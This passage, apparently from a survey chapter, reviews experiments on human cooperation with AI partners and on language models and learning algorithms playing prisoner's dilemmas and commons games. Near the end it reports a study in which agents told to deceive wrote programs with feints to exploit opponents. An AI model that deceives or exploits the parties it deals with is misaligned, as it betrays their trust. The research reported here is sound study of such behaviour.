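The one-shot result differs from the 49 and 36 percent that Karpus and colleagues found, and the payment rule is an obvious reason. In the American experiment nobody received the AI's points, while in the one-shot experiment a person stood to gain from the agent's. Von Schenk and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty should be small when a person stands to gain, and a small penalty is hard to detect. With one choice per person, an experiment would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 30 and 24 percent. Even if the true gap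 were 13 points, an exact repeat of the American experiment would detect it only about half the time with a two-tailed test.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose a player has the average guilt and envy towards humans that von Schenk and colleagues estimated, 0.35 and 0.07. In the American prisoner's dilemma, she should cooperate with a human only if she is at least 88 percent sure that he will cooperate. Many people like her would defect against both humans and machines, which keeps the machine penalty small. In the Trust game, she has already seen her partner cooperate, so her choice depends on her concern for him. This may be why the American penalty was 41 points in the Trust game and only 13 in the prisoner's dilemma.

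Repeated games give players a selfish reason to cooperate. With the American payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 30 points now. If her partner retaliates and both defect in the next round, she loses 40. A selfish player who looks one round ahead should cooperate only if she thinks the chance of retaliation is above 75%. If she expects a human to retaliate but a machine to forgive her, she will exploit only the machine, even though she cares about neither. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* also reports experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines.

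The instructions and the participants also differed. The American participants were online workers who read about software still in development, while Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues told people in a laboratory about an agent playing for somebody. The Japanese results show that people in different places can respond differently to the same instructions. Conversation can matter too. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people who chatted with an AI initially cooperated with it about as much as people do with each other.

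People do not always exploit a partner more when they are told it is a machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), only about 10 to 20 percent of participants defected in a prisoner's dilemma while expecting their partner to cooperate, whether the researchers had described the partner as a human or an AI. In the American experiment, the figures were 17 percent with a human and 24 percent with the AI.

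### Does cooperation depend on caring about the partner?

The best evidence that a machine's payoff matters to people comes from von Schenk and colleagues, because they kept the machine the same and changed only who got its earnings. Generous choices fell from 24 to 9 percent when nobody got the earnings. Confusion, habit and a wish to look good to the experimenter would not obviously explain this fall. But participants were dividing money, sometimes after a move by their partner, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in a prisoner's dilemma.

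Reciprocity also depended on who would get the money. When a human partner had made a kind move, participants put more weight on his earnings. They did much the same when a machine had made the move and its earnings would go to another participant, who had decided nothing. This is hard to explain with Rabin's model, in which people repay good intentions, or with simple altruism, in which the machine's earlier move shouldn't matter.

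On the other hand, 36 percent of the Americans and 42 percent of the Japanese cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with an AI whose points went to nobody. The American rate was almost three quarters of the rate with a human partner, so simple subtraction suggests that only about a quarter of the Americans' cooperation with humans depended on the partner being human.

The subtraction probably underestimates how much people care, because some participants may have assumed that somebody would get the AI's points, or felt sorry for the AI itself. Others may have cooperated out of a habit learned from dealing with people they care about. Von Schenk and colleagues found that participants gave some weight to the points total even when nobody received the machine's share. Mutual cooperation produces the largest total in the American game (140 points, compared with 100 or 60), so a preference for larger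 totals could explain some of the cooperation with the AI.

The subtraction could also overestimate how much people care about a partner's earnings, because a machine differs from a human in other ways. People may not think it can be wronged, or may think that a programmer arranged its cooperation and that it therefore isn't a sacrifice that deserves one in return.

To separate the effect of the money from these other differences, an experimenter could have people play a prisoner's dilemma with a human partner and tell both players that nobody will receive the partner's earnings. If 36 percent of Americans cooperated with this partner, as they did with the AI, the missing money would be enough to explain the whole machine penalty, but if 49 percent cooperated, it would explain none of the penalty.

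## Experiments on talk, disclosure and repeated play with machines

A talking machine can tell a player in advance how it will respond to her moves, which matters even to a selfish player if they will play again. In the October 2026 version of *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos combined talk with repeated play and found that people cooperated with an AI at least as much as with each other.

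### One conversation with GPT-5.2

In the experiment, 234 students at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. T, R, P and S were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, and after each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. The experimenters picked one game at random and paid the students 8 pence per point earned in it. Of the students, 180 played with GPT-5.2, a large language model from OpenAI, and were told so in the instructions. The other 54 played with fellow students.

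Some people who played with the AI could not chat with it, others chatted once before each game, and others chatted before every round. Anwar and Georgalos then estimated which strategies best explained people's moves.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' cooperation rate | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
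| Grim | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Tit for Tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Other | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Tit for Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. "Other" combines two strategies, one that punishes a defection for two rounds and one that repeats a move that went well and changes a move that went badly.

A single chat before the game raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and chatting again before every later round added less than one further point. Chatting also nearly eliminated the strategy of always defecting.

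The other strategies are harder to tell apart. If nobody defects, a player using Grim makes the same moves as one who always cooperates. When people could chat with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so there is little evidence behind the estimate that 40 percent would always cooperate with it. There is stronger statistical evidence that a smaller share of people played Tit for Tat against the AI than against humans.

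### Why talking helped

Even a selfish player has good reason to cooperate in this game. With these payoffs, Grim can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 35 percent, and here it was 80 percent. A game lasts five rounds on average, so two cooperators can expect 150 points each. Someone who always defects against a partner using Grim or Tit for Tat can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of four more, or 105 in all. That is 45 points less than she could expect from cooperating, a difference of £3.60 if the experimenters pick that game for payment.

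The AI did behave much like such a partner. Without chat, it cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of games, and it nearly always punished defection. But only 58 percent of the people who could not chat with it cooperated in the first round, compared with about 90 percent of those who could. The AI cooperated in the first round at nearly the same rate in every treatment, so the difference came from the people.

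The simplest explanation is that people without chat didn't know what to expect. A selfish player should choose Grim over constant defection if she thinks there is more than a 27 percent chance that her partner is also using Grim. Many people may have put the chance lower, or thought that the AI's moves would not depend on theirs. They seem to have learned from experience, because both players cooperated in 34 percent of rounds in the first three games and 52 percent in the last three. Each game was with a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of earlier games, so the increase can't be due to the AI learning about them.

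In the chats before play, the AI promised to cooperate 98 percent of the time and threatened to punish defection 96 percent of the time. People made such threats in 11 percent of chats. They asked the AI about its plans more often than they asked each other. Whether the other player could be relied on came up in 12 to 15 percent of what people wrote to the AI, compared with 2 percent of what they wrote to other students.

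Nobody asked the participants what they expected the AI to do, so we can only infer that their expectations changed. Other evidence is mixed. The Americans who played one-shot games with an AI expected about as much cooperation from it as from a human. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues in which people were less inclined to believe individual promises written by AI, although overall trust was similar.

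Anwar and Georgalos also report that players almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. They suggest that people feel bound by promises to a machine, but their figures combine people's messages with the AI's. When the two chatted before every round, the AI made about 544 of the 558 threats and nearly all the promises of conditional cooperation, so the figures mostly show whether GPT-5.2 kept its word to people.

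### How the comparison group changed the conclusion

The March 2026 version of the study was gloomier. It concluded that people cooperated with AI but didn't trust it as they trusted each other, and that they relied on Grim for protection. In both versions, 126 people had chatted with the AI, and cooperation with it was a little over 80 percent. The main change was in the human pairs that Anwar and Georgalos compared them with.

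In March the researchers used data for comparison from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people who talked before every round cooperated about 90 percent of the time. By October they had tested their own human pairs, who cooperated 76 percent of the time. The 85 percent cooperation rate with the AI is lower than the first human rate but higher than the second. The account of people's strategies also changed. In March, people who talked before every round seemed to cooperate unconditionally with each other, but in October they seemed to do so with the AI.

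The new comparison is better in one important way, because both the human pairs and the people facing the AI played without random errors. Dvorak and Fehrler's game randomly reversed one move in ten, which makes it riskier to cooperate. But the new human pairs had only 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people with the AI had 120, partly because the AI took time to reply. The typical message between humans was two words long, and the human pairs might have cooperated more if they had had more time.

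The AI's 8-point advantage was not quite statistically significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The data from those games are compatible with a disadvantage of about 7 points as well as with an advantage.

Anwar and Georgalos also had no group of humans who played each other without chat. They suggest that a machine penalty was present without communication and disappeared with it, but their experiment can't show this, because we don't know whether human pairs would have cooperated more than 49 percent of the time without chat. Dvorak and Fehrler's silent pairs cooperated only 26 percent of the time, though their game was harder.

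The two treatments with chat and an AI took place in Lancaster, and the other two in Birmingham. The procedures were the same and the students were probably similar, so it would be surprising if location explained a 35-point effect, though it could more easily explain an 8-point one.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair partners

Talk can also be tested in games where partners don't meet again. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 Chinese students play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 80, 70, 40 and 10. Before choosing, each partner sent the other two messages.

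The partner was either another student or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with one of three personas. The "cooperative" AI was told to care about both players' payoffs, and the "selfish" AI to care only about its own. The "fair" AI was told to maximize its own payoff while also valuing fairness and the other player's payoff, though less than its own. The instructions did not specify when to cooperate or whether to keep promises.

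Half the students knew whether they were playing with humans or machines. The table gives their results. The last column compares how often people cooperated with each AI and with a human.

| Partner | Agreed to cooperate | Participants broke the agreement | Partner broke the agreement | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% | – |
| Fair AI | 88% | 57% | 10% | 4 points lower |
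| Cooperative AI | 81% | 68% | 0% | 17 points lower |
| Selfish AI | 80% | 79% | 72% | 27 points lower |

Only for the fair AI was the gap, at 4 points, not statistically significant. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be as large as the 13 points in the American prisoner's dilemma.

People were still more willing to break their word to the fair AI than to a human, but they also made agreements with it more often, so the cooperation rates were similar. With a human, people agreed in 76 percent of rounds and kept the agreement 55 percent of the time, so they cooperated after an agreement in about 41 percent of rounds. With the fair AI, they agreed in 88 percent of rounds and kept the agreement 43 percent of the time, which gives about 38 percent.

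Wang and colleagues think the fair AI did better than the cooperative one because people respond well to a partner that is willing to cooperate but also willing to stop. They point to a curve on which human cooperation rises as the AI breaks a few promises and falls as it breaks many. But the cooperative AI never broke its promises, the fair AI sometimes did and the selfish AI usually did, so the curve may mostly reflect other differences between the three personas. To find out whether breaking a few promises makes people more cooperative, an experimenter would have to vary how often a single persona breaks them.

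Where the sessions took place is also a problem. Among students who knew what their partner was, those who played with a human, the cooperative AI or the selfish AI were in Kunming, while those who played with the fair AI, the only AI that closed the gap, were in Xi'an. The other half of the experiment is somewhat reassuring. Those students knew only that their partner might be a human or a machine, and the human and fair AI treatments both took place in Xi'an. Cooperation was only 2 points lower with the fair AI than with a human. But this doesn't show how people in Xi'an would treat a partner they had been told was a machine.

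### Hiding that the partner is a machine

Before large language models, researchers had to write a machine's messages themselves. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Jacob Crandall and colleagues showed in *Cooperating with Machines* (2018) that giving a program such messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people, to about the level seen between humans.

The program could also get people to cooperate without talking. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma (*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*). About half played with a human, and the others played with S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The experimenters correctly told about half of each group whether their partner was a human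 or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

People cooperated 46 percent of the time with the bot and 41 percent with a human. Cooperation declined over the game with human partners but stayed steady with the bot. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was, which eliminated the bot's advantage when people knew what it was.

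The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even between people whose partners had made the same earlier moves. So it seems to have changed how people responded to their partner's behaviour more than it changed their first move.

The bot's own learning may explain part of the later difference. S++ starts by aiming for the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowers its target when it earns less. When people knew they were playing a bot, they defected more, so S++ lowered its target and became less likely to try to restore cooperation. A small initial prejudice could grow this way. But the bot label also reduced cooperation among people whose partner was really human, so the bot's learning can't be the whole explanation.

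Telling another 190 participants that they would do better to treat the bot as a human had no noticeable effect. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more. General advice may be less convincing than a partner's explanation of what it will do if the player defects.

### Rewards and punishments

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, used a similar deception to keep the partners' behaviour from affecting the comparison. Nearly 2,000 people played in all-human groups of four, but some believed that the other three were machines. In each of 20 rounds, players could put tokens into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so a player who put in a token got back 0.4 and gave each of the others 0.4.

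The gaps in the table are the 95 percent ranges for how much less people contributed when they thought that their partners were machines.

| What players could do after each round | Gap in contributions (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player contributed | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward others, at a cost | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish others, at a cost | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

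Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the gap disappeared only when both were available. With both instead of one, people who thought they were playing with machines contributed 1.8 tokens more, while those who knew their partners were human contributed 1 token less. That 1-token fall could be due to chance, but it accounts for about a third of the apparent closing of the gap.

Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on patterns they found afterwards. When only rewards were available, people who believed they were playing with machines often cut their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if to see whether they could get the same rewards for less. This pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible. Players punished each other in only 2 to 4 percent of cases, so the threat of punishment may have mattered more than actual punishment.

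People also rewarded supposed machines less often than humans. When rewards were the only option, they took 73 percent of their opportunities to reward humans and 47 percent of those to reward machines. When they had both options, they contributed about as much with machines as with humans, but they still treated the two differently, rewarding humans more often (46 percent compared with 31).

### Why the penalty appears in some experiments and not others

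Some machine penalty seems to remain when people have repeated play or talk but not both. The table compares four prisoner's dilemmas in which people knew, or thought they knew, whether their partner was a human or a machine.

| Experiment | Talk | Same partner again | Cooperation with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | No | No | 13 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | 4 to 27 points lower |
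| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | No | Yes | About 10 points lower |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | 8 points higher |

The experiments also differ in payoffs, countries and machines, so the table is only suggestive. But there is good reason to expect talk and repetition to work together. Repetition helps only if a player expects her partner to retaliate, and people have much less experience of how programs react to being cheated than of how other people do. GPT-5.2 removed much of this doubt by stating its rule before play began. In a one-shot game, a selfish player who believes the cooperative AI's promise learns only that she can get 80 points instead of 70 by defecting.

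The choice of human partners for comparison also matters. People cooperated 27 points less with the selfish AI than with a human, but the AI broke 72 percent of its agreements, and people might have treated an equally treacherous human the same way. The difference shows that people defend themselves against cheats, but it is weak evidence of prejudice against machines. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and Makovi and colleagues provide better evidence of prejudice, because in their experiments labelling a partner as a machine was enough to reduce cooperation.

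### Incentives or regard for the partner?

The high cooperation with GPT-5.2 is poor evidence that people care about an AI. Someone who cared only about their own points should still have cooperated, because GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation, threatened to retaliate and usually made defection unprofitable. The chats may have made people like it more, but the results can be explained without this. If liking were important, we might expect further conversation to raise cooperation, and it hardly did.

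Comparing one-shot and repeated games gives a rough estimate of how much cooperation depends on the incentive created by future rounds. In the one-shot games, people made and kept an agreement with the fair AI in about 38 percent of rounds. In the repeated games with chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 85 percent of the time. This suggests that around half of the cooperation in the repeated games depended on the prospect of further rounds. The estimate could easily be wrong by a wide margin, because the students, payoffs and AI models were all different, and it leaves out any cooperation in the one-shot games without an agreement.

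We also can't attribute all of the remaining 38 percent to concern for the AI. Some students may have kept their word out of habit, or because they would feel like liars if they broke it, whoever their partner was. A direct test would let people chat with a human or an AI and then tell them that the next round is the last. Selfish players would defect in that round, so the difference in cooperation with human and AI partners would show how much more people cared about a human.

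The students' treatment of the cooperative AI suggests that they cared about it very little. After ten rounds in which it had kept every agreement, they rated its trustworthiness at 2.4 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair AI and −0.6 for other students. Yet they broke 68 percent of their agreements with it. Each time, they gained 10 points, worth 0.6 yuan, and the AI lost 60. Anyone who was confident that the AI would cooperate, and who valued its points at more than a sixth of their own, would have kept the agreement. Distrust can hardly explain why so many students broke theirs. But the experiment had no comparable group of humans who always kept their word, so some of these students might also have broken an agreement with a reliable human for 0.6 yuan.

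## Experiments in which AI systems play each other

Researchers can also have two AI systems play the prisoner's dilemma with each other. What these experiments show about the systems' preferences depends on what a payoff means to an AI player.

### What a payoff is to an AI player

A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. In a prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter can set this reward equal to the algorithm's own points. The game form then matches the game much more closely than it ever does with human subjects, because the reward doesn't include the partner's points unless a programmer adds them.

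For a large language model, the points are usually just numbers in a prompt. Phelps and Russell (2025) explain in *The machine psychology of cooperation* that a model such as GPT-3.5 first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and that people then help train it to give acceptable answers. This training is over by the time the model plays, so getting 5 points instead of 3 doesn't change it. The model may pursue the points because the prompt tells it to, or because people in its training text usually try to win games, or it may not pursue them at all.

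Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 different roles before it played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some roles were altruistic or cooperative, such as a "selfless philanthropist", and others were selfish or competitive, such as a "ruthless equities trader". The model cooperated most in the first group and least in the second, with a neutral control in between. Because its moves changed with the role, it makes more sense to attribute the preferences they reveal to the model and the prompt together than to the model alone. This is also a reason to be suspicious of any claim about a model's preferences that rests on a single prompt.

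### Learning algorithms compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with a simple kind of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. In its basic form, the algorithm remembers only the last round, which had one of four outcomes. For each outcome it keeps two estimates, one of the long-run value of cooperating next and one of the value of defecting. After each round, it updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

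new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (points from this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on the future, which plays the same role as the chance of another round. The algorithm usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore, less often as training goes on. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training each pair once neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total, then recorded the next 1,000 rounds.

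The researchers used the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments (T, P and S of 50, 25 and 12, with a reward of 32, 40 or 48). They pooled most of the human data from earlier experiments, and another 240 people in Germany played the four games that nobody had tested. Each cell of the table gives the algorithms' cooperation rate, then the people's.

| Chance of another round | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
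|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 3/4 | 0%, 19% | 0%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 9/10 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 19/20 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

People and the algorithms both cooperated more when the reward was higher and, with one small exception, when another round was more likely. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

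The algorithms are designed to maximize only their own points, but they are not ideal selfish players, so the gap between them and people does not measure how much people care about each other. When the reward is 40 and the chance of another round is three quarters, Grim is worthwhile for a selfish player even if the chance that the partner also plays Grim is only 27 percent. The algorithms cooperated in less than 1 percent of rounds, so they missed an opportunity that selfish people could have taken. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people can guess each other's intentions and have been learning to cooperate all their lives, while an algorithm starts from nothing.

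The result also depends on how the programmer sets up the algorithm. With a reward of 40 and a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperation fell from 39 to about 20 percent when the researchers made the algorithms explore much more. But in the two games most favourable to cooperation, these algorithms cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people, and up to 14 points more if they could remember two rounds.

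People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the four games where people cooperated most, Tit for Tat and Grim accounted for 83 to 95 percent of the strategies they seemed to be using. Some algorithms learned Tit for Tat, but many learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. Others learned "win-shift, lose-shift", which Kasberger and colleagues say nobody had documented before. It cooperates only if both players defected in the last round, so two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the reward for mutual cooperation is 48 points, they average 36.5 points a round.

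The researchers suggest that this could happen because, during a long spell of mutual defection, the estimated value of defecting may fall below that of cooperating. If both algorithms switch at about the same time, each gets the reward, and both learn to cooperate after mutual defection. A constant defector could exploit the strategy, but when the reward is 48 it would gain only 2 points every other round, so there is little to make the algorithms unlearn it. We know exactly what the algorithms were learning to maximize, and they were doing it badly, but someone who tried to infer their preferences from their moves might conclude that they preferred variety.

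In these experiments, each algorithm had trained with a single partner. People in laboratories change partners between games, so Kasberger and colleagues also tried groups of ten algorithms that changed partners too. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except in the two most favourable games. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and Grim became the main cooperative strategy. An algorithm's partners during training can therefore affect its strategy as much as the payoffs do.

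An earlier version of the study included GPT-3.5, whose cooperation rate did not change with either the reward or the chance of another round. The Q-learners had developed their strategies from the payoffs over millions of rounds, whereas GPT-3.5 had encountered the payoffs only as text.

### Small language models and people

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the early language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people and slow to retaliate against partners who seldom defected. GPT-4 was much less forgiving. In experiments that Elif Akata and colleagues published in 2025, it tended to keep defecting after its partner had defected once. These models are now old, and their successors differ too much from them for us to generalize.

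Some small models still cooperate much more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five models that anyone can download and run. Each played 100 rounds with T, R, P and S equal to 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they called the moves blue and yellow, told the model that it was a human with a limited ability to calculate, and asked it to maximize its total points. In one condition the model had the same partner throughout, and in the other it was told that its partner would change.

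In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. We would expect this difference if they were partly trying to keep a good partner. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

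With changing partners, nobody can punish a defection later, so a player who wants points should defect. Qwen got 300 points by always cooperating with a partner that also always cooperated, but would have got 400 by always defecting. Either Qwen wasn't pursuing the points, despite the instructions, or it didn't work out how to get more of them.

The experiment is small, with one run of 100 rounds for each model in each condition, and it includes no tests of statistical significance. The comparison with people is also partly unfair, because people with changing partners met a lot of defection, which would discourage anyone from cooperating, while Qwen met none. We can't tell whether Qwen would have kept cooperating with a partner that defected.

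### Larger and newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The ten cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's example, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt contains the rules, the number of rounds (ten), the moves so far and a request for a choice, but doesn't specify a goal.

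| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | Under 3% |

Models from the same company can differ as much as these three. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-5 Nano hardly ever did. Google's small models became more cooperative, from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A general claim that AI systems cooperate, or that they defect, is therefore likely to be false of many of them.

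The overall cooperation rates are not fully comparable, because the large and small models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and seven other large models played only against fixed strategies, such as Tit for Tat and constant defection, and met each one once. GPT-5 Nano and the other small models also played against one another. Over ten rounds, a player using Tit for Tat cooperates ten times with a constant cooperator but only once with a constant defector, so a player's average depends on its opponents. Affonso suggests that cooperation may increase with ability among Anthropic's models, because the small ones cooperated about 40 percent of the time and the large ones about 70 percent. But the small models also played against GPT-5 Nano, which may explain part of the difference.

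A player whose only goal is points should defect in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro did so every time, after cooperating in more than half of the earlier rounds, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more often than not. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. Another possibility is that it copies its partner's last move. It would then cooperate in round ten with anyone who cooperated in round nine, whether or not it took the end of the game into account.

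In one-shot games, recent models are much less cooperative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told them to pursue their own payoffs. All of the recent models defected throughout, whether or not they could reason at length before answering. By comparison, even the least cooperative group of students in Santa Barbara cooperated 23 percent of the time.

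Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that should make cooperation rational for selfish players. The models could play repeatedly, see what a new partner had done to others, sign contracts to pay each other, or hand their choice to a mediator whose plan both could read. For example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect for a player if only she uses it. Two players who use it get 2 each. If one of them defects on her own instead, the mediator defects for the other, and both get 1. Using the mediator is also safe, because a player whose partner defects gets 1 whether she uses the mediator or defects herself.

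Contracts and mediation worked best at encouraging cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when models played with a variety of partners. In their written reasoning, the models justified most of their choices at least partly by their own payoffs. Like the players in game theory textbooks, they cooperated when the rules gave them a selfish reason to and otherwise defected.

### Groups that share a resource

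A group of players who share a fishery or a forest can destroy it altogether. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game of this kind for large groups. In each round, a defector takes an equal share of the stock and a cooperator takes half as much. If S′ is left, it grows to

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k),

where k is the most the environment can support.

If everyone cooperates when the stock is full, half of it is left and grows back completely. If everyone defects, each player gets as much in one round as cooperation would have brought in two, and nothing in later rounds. If only some players cooperate, the outcome depends on whether a small stock can recover. When a fraction f of the players cooperate, f/2 of the stock is left, and if the stock is small, this remainder roughly triples. The stock therefore recovers only if 3f/2 is more than 1, which means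 f must be above two thirds. In a group of ten, three constant defectors would eventually reduce the stock to about a fifth of its maximum, and a fourth would destroy it.

In a simulation called GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a supply of clean water, and most groups used up the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures came from models that could not work out the long-term consequences of taking too much. In a later experiment by Willis and colleagues, agents that explicitly considered future consequences did better. If that explanation is right, the overuse in GovSim is poor evidence that the models were selfish, because a selfish player who understood the rules would also want some fish left.

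However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by doing so. Better reasoning could make a model less cooperative in one game and more cooperative in another. In a one-shot game with a common fund, a selfish player who reasons well contributes nothing, while in a fishery that might collapse she has some reason to limit her catch.

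All the agents in GovSim had the same rights, like the fishers of Alanya under their rota. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a simulation in which one agent, the ruler, may take everything the others leave, so the others have little reason to save fish unless they expect the ruler to show restraint.

### Programs that other players can read

Because language models can write programs, researchers can now use them to test Tennenholtz's idea of players who read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 percent of the time. A version of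 FairBot that relied on o4-mini's predictions instead of a proof would therefore sometimes cooperate with a defector.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other for ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's code. After every ten rounds, the agents could look at the code they had just faced and rewrite their own, for ten stages in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their points, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

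The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they wrote programs with feints. But they did not score much better than their opponents. This may be because a trick is hard to repeat once the victim has read it. All the agents used the same model, though, so we can't tell from the experiment how an agent that is worse at reading programs would fare against a clever deceiver.

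Proofs could protect the weak reader. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides a library of eight simple programs, with a proof of what happens when any two of them meet. People wrote some of the proofs and a language model wrote others, but Lean, a program for checking mathematics, verifies them all, so nobody has to trust the language model. This method may not work for the long, messy programs that agents write for themselves.

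The players in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) write their strategies in ordinary language, and a language model decides what would happen. One strategy, Mirror, announces, "I will treat you as you would treat me." Two Mirrors would satisfy this rule if both were generous, but also if both were selfish. The paper argues that they should cooperate, because Mirror belongs to the same tradition as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating. Two FairBots face a similar circularity, but it follows from Löb's theorem that they cooperate. Two Mirrors have to rely on a human custom. A language model may have learned this custom from its training text, but an alien would probably not know it.

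### A game the models have read about

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. A model that recognizes the game may repeat textbook advice, so its choice may not show what it would do in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models did as well as the best of 240 well-known strategies. The prompt named the game and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect", so the models may have been drawing on published accounts of earlier tournaments. The evidence is also weak because the paper does not name the models and contradicts itself about whether they adapted to a change of strategy faster or more slowly than people.

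The simplest precaution is to disguise the game. Affonso labelled the moves with random pairs of letters, such as J and F, and Gao and Raffo used colours. Neither disguise is very good, because the payoffs are still visible and the colours come from published experiments with people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner went further by removing comments from their programs and replacing all the names with meaningless strings. o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 88 to 84 percent, which suggests it was mostly following the code and not just recognizing a famous name.

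They also used a less familiar dilemma, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gains a point for a coin of her own colour and loses two points when the other player takes one of hers. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. A model has no textbook equivalent of Tit for Tat to copy, and it must work out how to move around the grid as well as whether to cooperate.

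Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how much a model cooperates, even when the payoffs stay the same. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4 cooperated as much as it could when the prompt described two friends, and as little as it could when it described business leaders, environmental negotiators or rival colleagues. This isn't necessarily irrational. People treat their friends differently too, and the model may have taken the word "friend" to mean that more was at stake than the points. To find out how a model responds to the payoffs, an experimenter has to vary the payoffs and the story separately.

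### Points that buy nothing

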